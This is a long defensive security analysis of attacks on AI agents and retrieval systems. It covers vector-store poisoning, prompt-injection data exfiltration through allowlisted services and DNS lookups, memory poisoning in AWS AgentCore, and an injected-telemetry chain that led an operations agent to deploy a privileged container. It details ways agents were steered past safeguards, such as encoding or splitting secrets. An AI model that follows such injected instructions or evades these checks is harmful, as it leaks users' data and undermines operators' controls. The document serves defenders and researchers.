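One proposed defence multiplies all vectors by a secret number. This fails because multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so the cosine similarity between vectors stays the same. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that an attacker can undo the change by rescaling the vectors. Encryption that preserves distances works better. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, it cut a score for overlap between the reconstructed and original text from 83 to 12.

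Deleting a passage may not remove its vector. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which vectors marked as deleted stayed in the index until the operator rebuilt it, and until then an attacker could still invert them to recover the text. Inversion is a secondary danger for the retailer because its store must return readable passages, which a thief with full access could take directly. Inversion matters more for a backup or cache that holds only vectors.

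### Planted passages

An attacker who can add text to a store can also reach other people's conversations, as the hostile ticket does. Each time a later search ranks the ticket among the top k passages, the ticket's instruction enters a new context.

An attacker can exploit similarity ranking by writing a ticket that repeats a common question almost word for word. The ticket's vector will be close to the question's, with a similarity near 1. In the example above, a ticket with the vector (8, 6) would score exactly 1 and push the manual out of the top two.

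The attack can work even if the search rarely returns the ticket. If the search returns it in one conversation in 10,000 and the model follows its instructions 2% of those times, a system handling one conversation a second, or 86,400 a day, would retrieve the ticket about nine times a day and the attack would succeed roughly once every six days. These inputs are invented, and an attack using a ticket about a more common question would succeed sooner.

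Defenders can screen passages before storing them, discard suspicious ones during the search, or keep untrusted text separate when the model writes its answer. Liu and colleagues cite a detector that caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless inputs. At that rate, if the retailer stored 1,000 tickets a night, staff would have about 15 harmless ones to review. But the attacks in that test were not adapted to evade the detector. In a 2026 study, attackers who knew how a document detector worked made it miss up to about 96% of malicious documents. In another study, coordinated false passages got past 70.3% of checks by several cooperating models.

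Those figures give only a rough idea of the danger to the retailer, because many poisoning studies try to cause a wrong answer rather than a tool call. Leong's forged memo is closer to the retailer's case, since it entered through a document search and changed what agents did in later sessions.

An attacker with write access to the database can also plant vectors directly. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found that this attack grew stronger as the attacker exported more of the database, though exporting a tenth was enough on one of three datasets. Re-embedding all the documents with a new model removed the malicious vectors. It would not remove a hostile ticket, because the ticket's text would receive a new vector.

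### Searching with the user's own permissions

The main defence is to apply the user's permissions during the search. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend limiting each query to what the user may see, then filtering the results before they reach the model. If a person can't open a record in the normal application, an agent working for them shouldn't be able to retrieve it either. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends giving the agent a separate identity, but that is not enough here because one assistant serves every customer.

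The retailer could label each ticket with its owner's account number and search only the manuals and the tickets with the current customer's number. In the example, the search would then return the manual and the customer's own ticket. As with rules for tool calls, the account number has to come from the login session. A stricter design keeps a separate collection for each group of users. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as the strongest isolation, but storage and complexity grow with the number of groups.

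In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item when the software checked permission before ranking, and the searches found more of the evidence that users were entitled to see. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) moved 50,000 documents into PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database that can enforce permissions itself. This eliminated leaks between tenants and made searches within one tenant's data 74% faster. The security gain was small in absolute terms because, according to Liu and colleagues, only 0.2% of queries had leaked data before.

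This defence depends on correct labels. When Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open, it again copied protected text in 9.4 to 12.5% of cases. The retailer's search should therefore exclude any ticket without an owner.

The rule also limits planted passages, because if customers can retrieve only their own tickets, a hostile ticket can reach only the customer who wrote it. However, the assistant can no longer use one customer's solved problem to help another. Staff could instead write a help article about the problem, and could remove addresses and hidden instructions as they write it.

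Shared documents remain exposed because any customer can copy them all through repeated questions, and a hostile passage in one can reach every customer. Only 16 of the 118 studies in Liu and colleagues' survey considered an attacker with legitimate access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that retrieval permissions also don't protect secrets in the system prompt, because those enter the context without a search.

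The most serious gap is in protecting sessions run by privileged users. A support manager is allowed to read every ticket, so permission checks on the search don't keep a hostile ticket out of a session that can also export records. The retailer could remove the export tool from any conversation that has retrieved a customer's text, but managers would then have to start a new conversation to export records.

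## Data leaving through permitted destinations

The retailer's network rules allow traffic only to the model provider, the ticketing service and object storage. Whether they would keep copied records from reaching an attacker depends on what they can check about a connection.

### What an egress rule checks

The simplest egress rule checks the destination IP address of each outgoing connection against a list. Such lists are hard to maintain for large services, which change their addresses and share them among many customers. A domain rule instead uses the server's name, which a firewall can usually read at the start of an encrypted connection. *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), HKU SPACE AI Hub's repost of an AWS article, describes using AWS Network Firewall to filter traffic by domain for agents that browse the web or run code in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private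 network inside a cloud account. An operator can also allow a whole service, for example by opening a private connection from the VPC to AWS's object storage while blocking internet access.

All these rules approve a destination, not the account that receives the data there. The receiving account usually appears only inside the encrypted request, as a key or part of a path, where the firewall can't read it. An attacker with an account on the same service can therefore receive data at an approved destination. Object storage is a partial exception, because the name of a bucket (a storage area) can be part of the domain name. A strict rule could list only the retailer's buckets, but a rule that allows all of the provider's storage domains is easier to write and also allows the attacker's bucket.

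### Secrets that left during a page summary

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent leaks secrets when nothing restricts its connections. The test system ran on local machines and used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The agent automatically fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned, which added the page's title, description and text to the context that held the secrets. The user always asked for a summary of the page, and an instruction planted in the page told the agent to send a secret to the attacker's server in a web request.

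The researchers put the instruction in a page's title, description, body or link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the agent to send the secret in one request or split it across four. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The attacker's server received at least one request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%, which the abstract gives as about 0.89. It received none in 120 runs with harmless pages.

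In 95% of the successful attacks, the secret appeared only in the network request, and the user received an ordinary summary. A filter that inspects the model's answers would have missed these attacks. The retailer would also miss such attacks if it checked only what its assistant tells customers.

Splitting the secret into four pieces made the attack less reliable. The server received a request in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the agent had to send everything at once. Lan and colleagues also report that splitting reduced leakage in the first request from 96.7% of runs to 26.3%. They present splitting as a way to get past filters that examine one request at a time.

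That figure is hard to interpret. The paper counts any fragment of a secret as a leak, so a first request carrying a quarter of the key should count. Either the measuring software failed to recognise fragments, which would support the paper's point, or many first requests carried nothing useful, which would not. The reported rate for the first three requests together is 15.8%, lower than the rate for the first request alone, which is impossible under the paper's definition. The paper doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived. Splitting a secret is a sound idea, but the experiment doesn't show how well it works.

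### Warnings in the prompt and controls on the network

Lan and colleagues then tested each defence 30 times against the version of the attack with the instruction in the page's body, direct delivery and a single request.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which the secret left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
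| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist gives the clearest result. The agent tried to send the secret every time, and the software blocked each attempt because the attacker's domain was not on the list. It would block these attempts from any model, even one that always followed the attacker's instructions.

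The other zeros are weaker evidence. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path containing certain words, and the example attack printed by Lan and colleagues uses one of them. An attacker could use a different word. The last two filters worked outside the model, so they should not have changed how often it tried to send the secret, yet attempts fell to 23.3% with one and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the filter was active, but they describe no way for the model to know about the filter. These runs probably differed from the baseline in some other way.

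Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker, with secrets already in the context, a minimal system prompt and one small model, so the 88.1% rate is also not a forecast for other agents. They argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Trajectory Labs' tests of newer coding agents don't support this as a general rule, since some of those agents resisted every attempt.

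However, larger models can leak this way too. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, got ChatGPT 5.2 to send a fictitious user's birthday to their server as part of a web address. They report this as a proof of concept, without a success rate. A separate test on ChatGPT 5.3 measured only whether a page could redirect the model. Their new technique worked in 121 of 168 attempts, and an older one worked in 4 of 136. The attacker had to predict roughly what the user would ask.

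### Approved services, attackers' accounts

*Silent Egress* tested its allowlist against a clearly external domain. Security researchers have also tested agents that were allowed to connect to services where anyone can open an account.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tested an assistant that managed a client's code repositories and build systems. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it an access token for their own repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The company had approved GitHub's domain, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal repositories and push them to the testers' account. GitHub had no flaw to fix, since the upload used a valid token. Help Net Security does not name the client or the assistant's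 maker and reports no response from either.

Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, found a similar way to get data out of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Luz works for Oasis Security, which sells software for managing the identities of programs and agents. Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that at the time could connect only to a short list of hosts. The list included software package repositories, companies that collect usage data and Anthropic's own API.

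Luz hid an instruction in a link that opened a chat with the user's message already typed. When the user sent the message, Claude searched earlier conversations for private information, wrote it to a file and uploaded the file to Anthropic's file service. The upload used the attacker's key, so the file went to their account.

The sandbox refused connections to unknown servers, and Claude declined to open suspicious-looking web addresses. Luz first considered sending the data to Anthropic's model as a prompt, but account holders can't read back the prompts sent with their keys. The file service worked because it stores uploads for the account holder. The attacker could not download an uploaded file directly but could ask Claude to show its contents in a new conversation. An approved domain can offer both harmless and dangerous functions, and a domain rule must allow or block them all.

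Anthropic had known about this route for months when Luz published in March 2026. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025) described it in October. Anthropic closed that report as out of scope, then said on 30 October that this had been a mistake and that such leaks were in scope. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that the attack needed network access, which was on by default on certain plans. Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) reported that the security company PromptArmor used the same route in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product with a domain allowlist. When Luz published, Anthropic had fixed the hidden text in links and was still addressing the remaining issues.

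Data can also leave through the victim's own account if the attacker can read what arrives there. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University attacked GitHub's Copilot agent. Guan hid an instruction in an issue (a public report attached to a code project), and a user assigned the issue to the agent. GitHub had protected the agent with a filter on the secrets it could see, a scanner for secrets in its output and a network firewall. The agent found four credentials that the filter hadn't blocked, encoded them so that the scanner didn't recognise them, and published them with an ordinary code push, which the firewall allowed.

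GitHub first called the problem a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500. In March it published plans for more narrowly scoped secrets and an egress firewall for its automation service. A firewall that still allowed pushes to the project would not stop this leak.

### Name lookups from an isolated sandbox

Some data can leave without a direct connection to the attacker's server. Before a program connects to a named server, it looks up the server's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). If no nearby DNS server has the answer stored, the query goes to a server run by the domain's owner, who can read the full name requested. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive stolen data by having code look up a name that starts with the data and ends with that domain.

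AWS advertised the Sandbox mode of its AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents, as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code inside the sandbox could still look up public domain names. In the first test, an attempted connection failed as intended, but the lookup had already reached the researchers' server. The researchers then built a channel that used DNS responses to send commands into the sandbox and DNS queries to send files out.

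The channel is slow but adequate for valuable records. Each lookup carried up to 60 characters of encoded data, or 45 bytes, because the encoding uses four characters for every three bytes. A 90-byte name and address would need two lookups, and a one-megabyte file would need about 22,000.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it. On 23 December AWS decided to correct the documentation instead. It said publicly that the service was operating as expected, that the sandbox needed lookups to reach object storage, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the channel after all on 15 April.

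Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same route independently and reported it to AWS in November 2025. AWS again advised using VPC mode, and also recommended filtering lookups.

That addition matters, as Gebala (2026) found in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* after testing all three network modes on 26 April. Sandbox mode no longer resolved outside names. Public mode had full internet access. VPC mode, which AWS recommended for isolation, still resolved outside names even though Gebala's network had no route to the internet. By default, AWS's DNS server in a VPC looks up any name for a program. Gebala did not set up a server to receive data, so the test showed an open path but did not complete a theft. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had already demonstrated that remaining step in Sandbox mode.

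The retailer may have the same gap, because its list of three destinations applies to connections and its pods probably send lookups through the same kind of server. None of the assistant's three tools lets the model choose a name to look up. A tool that opened couriers' web pages would let it do so, and a firewall might block the connection only after the lookup had sent the name out. In *Silent Egress*, the software checked the allowlist before the tool made any request, which avoids this problem for page fetching. That check would not help with a tool that runs the attacker's code.

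The April fix also left object storage open. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* shows that code in Sandbox mode could still read and write buckets in any AWS account, including those of other organisations. The code needed no execution role if the bucket was public or the attacker supplied a pre-signed link, a web address that carries temporary permission. Sonrai Security, which sells cloud security software, treats this as intended behaviour, and AWS now describes the mode as giving "limited external network access" that includes object storage. An automatic AWS compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter in either Sandbox or Public mode.

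### Where an allowlist works

These cases are consistent with the perfect score in *Silent Egress*. Lan and colleagues chose a domain that no sensible allowlist would contain, and warn that attackers could use compromised sites or redirects on trusted ones. An allowlist stops data from going to servers the company hasn't approved, but it fails when the attacker can receive data through a service on the list. The table gives the likely effect of four controls on each route.

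| Route out | Domain allowlist | Rule tied to the receiving account | Inspection of uploads | Filter on name lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own domain (Lan and colleagues) | Blocks it | Does not apply | Catches some | Blocks it |
| Attacker's GitHub account (Mandiant) | Misses it | Blocks it | May catch it | Misses it |
| Attacker's Anthropic account (Luz) | Misses it | Blocks it | May catch it | Misses it |
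| Attacker's storage bucket (Sonrai Security) | Misses it, unless the list names individual buckets | Blocks it | May catch it | Usually misses it |
| Victim's own code project (Guan) | Misses it | Misses it | Missed encoded secrets | Misses it |
| Name lookups (BeyondTrust) | Misses it, if it checks only connections | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks it |

All three of the retailer's permitted destinations are shared services, so the allowlist leaves the attacker several possible routes. It is still worth having, because without it an injected instruction could send data to any server on the internet. The attacker instead has to find out which services the retailer allows and open an account at one of them, and the provider can investigate and close that account.

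### Rules tied to an account

In the GitHub and Anthropic cases, the attacker supplied the credential for the receiving account. Narrowing the agent's own permissions limits what it can read, but would not have stopped either upload, because both used the attacker's credential. The same applies to uploads through a pre-signed link to a storage bucket. A control that blocks these uploads has to check which account receives the data, regardless of who signs the request.

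To restrict object storage traffic on AWS, Sonrai Security recommends running the interpreter in VPC mode and sending the traffic through a gateway endpoint, a private connection from the VPC to the storage service. The operator attaches a policy that names the permitted buckets, and AWS refuses requests for any others. For the retailer, this would block an export to a bucket that the attacker rents.

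The main drawback is the work of set-up and maintenance. Gebala's first attempts to run code in VPC mode timed out because a rule between the interpreter and its private connections was missing. Every new bucket also requires a change to the policy. Sonrai Security points out that AWS cannot make this choice for its customers, because it doesn't know which buckets they need and a new restriction could break legitimate work.

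For services outside the company's cloud account, the control depends on what each service supports. Microsoft's and Google's office services accept a header, added by the company's proxy, that lists the organisations whose accounts employees may use. For a service without such a feature, a proxy could decrypt each request and check the account itself. It could block pushes to any GitHub account except the company's, or replace the key in the sandbox's requests to Anthropic with the company's own. But the proxy would then hold valuable keys and see customers' text unencrypted, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the order database.

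Removing choices from the agent can take less work. Managers always want the retailer's export file in the company's own storage, so the export tool's code could fix the bucket's name instead of accepting a destination as an argument. A company can also remove shared services from the list of permitted destinations by keeping internal copies of what its programs download. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026) recommends that developers' machines fetch software packages only through an internal repository. That advice followed an intrusion that used a poisoned package, but it would also remove some public destinations from an agent's list. Someone then has to maintain the repository and approve new packages.

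### Inspecting what leaves

A proxy that decrypts traffic can also search uploads for sensitive data, a practice called data loss prevention. One common method looks for random-looking strings, because passwords and keys tend to be random. It calculates the Shannon entropy of a string,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The result is highest when every character is different. For a string of n characters the maximum is log₂ n, so a string of 16 characters can never exceed 4 bits.

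Lan and colleagues' filter blocked values longer than 10 characters whose entropy was above 4 bits. An attacker could evade it by splitting a key into pieces of 16 characters or fewer. The filter would also let some whole keys through, including the 20-character sample key Lan and colleagues use to illustrate splitting, which has an entropy of about 3.85 bits because two of its characters appear three times each. A lower threshold would catch more secrets but would also block more of the long identifiers in ordinary web requests.

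Encoding the data defeats filters that look for known words or patterns, as it did with GitHub's scanner. Other filters depend on labels, such as "confidential", that a company attaches to its files. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant described test engagements in which an attacker could change the labels to bypass the filter.

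Inspecting the contents of an exported file cannot show whether the export is legitimate, because a manager's file contains the same names, addresses and complaints as a stolen one. A filter strict enough to stop the theft would also stop the manager, unless it checked who had asked for the file and which account would receive it.

Lan and colleagues suggest comparing requests within a session and limiting their number, which would make splitting harder, but they didn't test either measure. Mandiant's March edition of *AI risk and resilience* advises watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database read followed immediately by a call to an outside service. The retailer would have to adapt this advice, because its assistant reads an order and then sends it to the model provider every time a customer asks about a delivery. A read of many customers' records followed by an upload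 would be a more useful signal.

### Filtering name lookups

The fix for leaks through DNS lookups is comparatively cheap and easy to test. Gebala added AWS's DNS filter, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, to the VPC, with one rule allowing AWS domain names and another blocking all others. The same code could then no longer resolve outside names but could still reach the AWS service it needed.

Gebala puts the price of the basic filter at $0.60 per million queries. If the retailer's assistant handled one conversation a second, with one query each, the filter would cost about $1.56 for 30 days. More advanced rules, which are meant to detect data hidden in names, cost $0.16 an hour for each VPC, or about $117 a month. The retailer probably doesn't need them for this assistant, which needs to look up only a few names. They are more useful for an agent that browses freely, for which a short list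 of permitted names isn't practical.

The larger drawback is that legitimate work fails whenever the list is incomplete. The retailer would need to add the model provider and the ticketing service to the list before switching the filter on, and add any new service later. The filter also cannot distinguish between buckets whose names all end in AWS's domain, so the retailer still needs the policy on the storage connection.

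### Separating sensitive data from outbound access

The most thorough remedy is to keep any session that has read sensitive data from sending anything out. Lan and colleagues propose an automated version based on taint tracking, a method from software security. The software marks web text as untrusted, along with any tool argument that text influenced. Before a marked argument reaches a network tool, the software blocks the call, asks a person or records it for review. The check would cover even a harmless-looking four-character fragment, because it depends on where the argument came from, not what it contains.

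Lan and colleagues did not build or test this system. Since a tool call doesn't reliably show whose words produced it, a strict tracker would mark all arguments as untrusted as soon as one untrusted passage arrived, and the agent could do little afterwards. A more permissive tracker would have to determine which passages had influenced each argument, and an attacker could try to cause errors in that step.

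Fixed designs are less flexible but more dependable. The retailer's application could send the ticketing service a code from a list of 20 kinds of problem instead of a free-text summary. Each code carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A 40-character address, at about 5 bits per character, contains about 200 bits, so an attacker would need nearly 50 conversations to extract one address through this field. Support staff would lose the summaries, but they could still open the full conversation inside the company's own system.

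The retailer could remove the outside model provider from its permitted destinations by using a model hosted by AWS over a private connection. It would then have fewer models to choose from, and AWS would process the customers' text instead.

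## Full chains demonstrated on AWS

The experiments described so far each measured one part of an attack, such as a tool call or an outgoing request. In 2026 two security companies connected such parts into full attacks. Zenity's research group, Zenity Labs, used a chat message to gain access to every other AI agent in the same AWS account and region. Straiker's attack started with a failed login and ended with encrypted files on a machine in a Kubernetes cluster. The two attacks follow the branches of the retailer's threat model, one into the cloud account and the other onto the host machine.

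### One message to a public agent

Zenity Labs published its AgentCorruption attack on 8 October 2026. It targeted Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's managed service for running AI agents. AWS runs each agent's container in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so agents are better separated than containers that share a node. The customer doesn't operate a Kubernetes cluster, so the attack had one fewer layer to cross than an attack on the retailer would.

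*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the first step. The researchers built a simple agent with a ready-made tool for web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch data from the metadata service inside its microVM and send the result to their server. The agent did so, which gave them temporary credentials for its execution role. The attack also worked with a tool that ran shell commands.

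This step took the attack from the application's code to the machine beneath it. It required an agent that strangers could chat with, a tool that could send a request to any address, and a metadata service that answered requests without a session. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* attributes the theft to AgentCore's use of version 1 of the service, which doesn't require one.

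A list of permitted destinations would have blocked the request to the researchers' server, but it might not have protected the credentials. An attacker who types the injection also reads the reply, so the agent could have printed the credentials in the chat.

The next step crossed into the cloud account. According to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026), the researchers copied the credentials to their own computer, checked with AWS that they worked, and then sent commands directly to AWS without further contact with the agent. This was possible because the credentials were valid outside AgentCore. A company can write a policy that rejects a role's requests from unfamiliar networks, but an attacker with a shell tool could then try to send the same commands from inside the microVM.

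The model's training, the system prompt and any chat filter could affect only the theft of the credentials. The rest of the attack was an ordinary cloud intrusion that a person or a short script could carry out without AI.

### A default role that covered the region

What the researchers could do next depended on the role. Each permission in an AWS role names an action and the resources it applies to, such as reading one particular storage area. The resource can also be a pattern that matches everything of its kind. The default role for AgentCore agents used broad patterns, so its permissions extended to all the AgentCore resources in the region, meaning the group of data centres where the agent ran. Cornelißen lists what each permission allowed:

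| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| List the names of log groups | Found the identifiers of all agents and memory stores in the region |
| Read container images | Downloaded other agents' source code and anything else in the images |
| Call agents | Used internal agents that their owners had never meant to make public |
| List and read stored sessions | Read users' private conversations |
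| Create and delete session records | Changed conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Read secrets and API keys | Obtained the keys that agents use for connected services |

The permission to list log groups let the researchers see log group names, which contained the identifiers they needed to call the other agents. A reviewer who approved each permission separately might have allowed this one without much thought, because revealing names but not the contents of any log looks harmless.

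A simple calculation shows how much a shared default can matter. Suppose a company runs 20 agents in one region, of which two are public, and each public agent independently has a 10% chance of being hijacked in a year. If every role covers only its own agent, the expected number of agents exposed is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If every role covers the region, one hijacked agent exposes all 20. The chance that this happens is

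1 − (1 − 0.1)² = 0.19

and the expected number exposed is 20 × 0.19 = 3.8, or 19 times as many. The figures are invented, but the effect on internal agents doesn't depend on them. With narrow roles, an agent that handles payroll is out of reach of this attack. With the broad role, it is as exposed as the company's weakest public chatbot.

### Instructions in other agents' memory

Stolen temporary credentials expire within hours, so to keep their access longer, the researchers wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory, which holds facts that an agent recalls in later conversations. According to Cornelißen, the entries told each agent to fetch a web address controlled by the attacker before every answer and to follow the instructions there. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) adds that poisoned entries kept forwarding users' later conversations to the attacker.

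In the promptware kill chain, fetching new instructions this way is command and control. Brodt and colleagues found that attackers rarely established it through prompts alone. AgentCorruption had an easier route because it could use stolen cloud permissions to write the first instruction.

Lu and Chen (2025) of Unit 42 had already described poisoning an agent's long-term memory through indirect prompt injection. This method often depends on the model storing the hostile rule. In Leong's tests, models that stored a warning instead did not leak data later. An attacker who writes directly to the memory store avoids that obstacle, but the agent must still follow the entry when it recalls it and have a tool that can fetch the attacker's page. Neither Cornelißen nor Spcnet.it reports how often the agents followed the entries.

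The poisoning was possible because one agent's role could write to another agent's memory, which few agents need to do. The poisoned entries also complicate the clean-up. AWS stores them outside the microVM, so they remain even after staff revoke the credentials and restart every agent from a clean image. The application's log may help staff find them, since an entry that an attacker wrote directly has no matching user request.

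The retailer's assistant has no long-term memory, but its vector store poses a similar danger. If the assistant's execution role could write to the store, an attacker who stole the role's credentials could plant passages without filing a ticket. The assistant only needs read access, and the nightly job that adds closed tickets can run under a separate role with write access.

### AWS's changes and its reply

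Zenity reported the metadata access to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. On 14 February, 51 days after the first report, AWS switched AgentCore to version 2 of the metadata service for newly deployed agents. It told Zenity on 25 February that it was working on the underlying cause. On 12 April it closed the first report as "informative", a label companies use for reports they don't treat as vulnerabilities.

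AWS took longer to fix the default role, whose permissions were unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. When Zenity checked again on 29 September, the role could no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or fetch passwords from AWS's Secrets Manager, and AWS had narrowed other permissions too. Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made the change, but it was between 161 and 260 days after the report. SC Media's brief dates the change to September, which is when Zenity noticed it.

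AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". According to Eswar, AWS also stressed that access to another customer's account requires explicit authorisation, and advised customers to give an agent's role no more privileges than the users who call the agent have. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that AWS had also initially judged name lookups from AgentCore's code sandbox to be intended functionality.

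AWS has a good case for supplying credentials through the metadata service. Software in a microVM needs them to call other AWS services, and because an agent's tools run in the same machine as the rest of the agent, it is hard to see how AWS could hide the credentials from a shell tool while still supplying them to the program that runs it. AWS warns in its documentation that any code or person inside the microVM can retrieve the role's credentials. Zenity sees this as a failure of isolation in the platform, since any tool that could send outbound traffic could reach the service. Version 2 of the service makes theft through simple page requests much harder, as Spcnet.it explains, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can run code.

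The argument is weaker for the role, because AWS chose its default permissions. A customer who accepted the default gave a public chatbot access to internal agents and their secrets, probably without realising it. The role broke AWS's own advice, since no member of the public should be able to read another agent's keys. The later change also suggests that agents did not need all of those permissions.

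AWS's point about separate accounts is useful to defenders because the default role didn't extend beyond the account. A company that ran its public agents in one account and its internal agents in another would have protected the internal ones from this attack, but it would have had to manage two sets of roles, logs and bills.

The changes may not protect customers with older agents, because the February change applied to newly deployed agents and a narrower default doesn't necessarily alter a role that a customer created earlier. Spcnet.it found no CVE identifier (the public catalogue number for a software flaw) for AgentCorruption, so a company that looks for weaknesses only by checking CVE identifiers would have missed the problem.

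### Other routes to an agent's credentials

Unit 42 found similarly broad roles in AgentCore's starter toolkit, which helps developers deploy an agent quickly. It published its study on 8 April 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*. The toolkit automatically created roles whose permissions applied across the AWS account. An agent with such a role could read and poison every other agent's memory, call other agents, use their code interpreters and download their container images. Unit 42 called this "Agent God Mode" and concluded that the toolkit's default settings favoured easy deployment over narrow permissions.

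Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* uses the toolkit's role in an attack scenario and identifies four paths from it, through memory, code interpreters, other running agents and stored images. The agreement between these companies is fairly strong evidence about the role, because anyone with an account can read a role's permissions, whereas a claim about how a model responds to an injection is harder to check.

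AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". The advice is sound, but developers have to replace the role when they are ready to launch, when the agent already works and the change could break it. The broad role also causes no errors that would remind them to replace it.

Limiting an agent's network access doesn't limit its role's permissions either. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* demonstrates this with AgentCore's code interpreter. The researchers noticed that sandboxed code could read object storage through AWS's API. Such requests need a signature, so the role's credentials had to be somewhere in the sandbox, and the researchers traced them to the metadata service. The sandbox couldn't reach most AWS services, but the same credentials worked outside it. Someone who copied them could therefore use permissions that had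 seemed harmless because the sandbox blocked their use.

BeyondTrust reached the credentials through faults in AgentCore's software development kit, the code library developers use to build on the service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes the attack, which BeyondTrust published on 28 September. The library includes a function that installs Python packages in the code interpreter. The function checked the package's name against an incomplete list of forbidden characters, then inserted the name into a shell command. A specially written name could therefore add a command of the attacker's choice.

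AWS fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-12530, in version 1.6.1 by replacing the list with a stricter rule about what a name may contain. BeyondTrust then got past the new rule by using the Python installer's notation for a package's optional extras. AWS fixed that flaw, CVE-2026-16796, in version 1.18.1. In both cases, stealing credentials required a vulnerable version of the library, a custom code interpreter with a role attached, and a package name that the attacker could influence.

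An injected instruction could supply such a name. According to BeyondTrust, possible sources include untrusted content that an agent processes and dependency files in an untrusted code project. A coding agent that read a hostile project could pass the name to the install function without any sign that it was unusual. AWS advises developers not to pass model-generated names to the function. The microVM's isolation held throughout, but it did not protect credentials that were already inside.

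A customer could fix these flaws by updating the library, but no update would narrow a role that the customer had made too broad. BeyondTrust therefore also recommends attaching no role to an interpreter whose code doesn't need AWS.

An attacker may not need the model even at the start. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports that a single AWS permission lets its holder read the credentials of any AgentCore execution role, bypassing the agent, the model and its guardrails. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes forged tool calls that reached agents' tools without a model turn. A company that tested only whether its models resist hostile text would miss both routes.

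### From a failed login to the host machine

In a test from August 2026, Straiker attacked an operations agent on AWS's managed Kubernetes service. The agent read telemetry (the records that software produces about its own condition) to monitor an online shop and repair faults.

The attacker needed no account because the attack began with a failed login to the public side of the shop. The login request carried false telemetry, which entered the agent's context and described a problem that didn't exist. The attack depended on the agent treating text from a stranger's request as a reliable report about the system. Shah's LogJack tests exploited the same weakness with instructions hidden in cloud logs.

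The agent then deployed a container as part of its supposed repair, which moved the attack from the application's code into the cluster. It could do this because the testers had given it broad permissions, including the right to create workloads. An operations agent has a better reason to hold this right than the retailer's support assistant, since many repairs involve starting or replacing containers.

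The cluster accepted the privileged container because the testers had set up no admission control. The attack then crossed to the host machine without exploiting a kernel flaw, because the container already had the necessary privileges.

On the host, the attacker's program encrypted the application's files and replaced the shop's pages with a ransom demand. It used AES-256-CBC, a standard encryption method whose key is too long to guess, so in a real attack the owner would have had to restore the files from backups. The agent tried to repair the damage, but the attack persisted for 20 minutes.

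Straiker points out that the attack required only one web request, with no credentials, earlier access or software vulnerability. It blames the agent's design, not Amazon Bedrock or the model. That is a fair description of this system, but the attack was this easy because of choices the testers had made. The same request would have achieved much less against an agent that could only read telemetry and suggest repairs.

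### Targets that the testers built

Both companies attacked their own agents. One success in such a test is enough to prove that the steps work together under certain settings, but it doesn't show how many companies use those settings.

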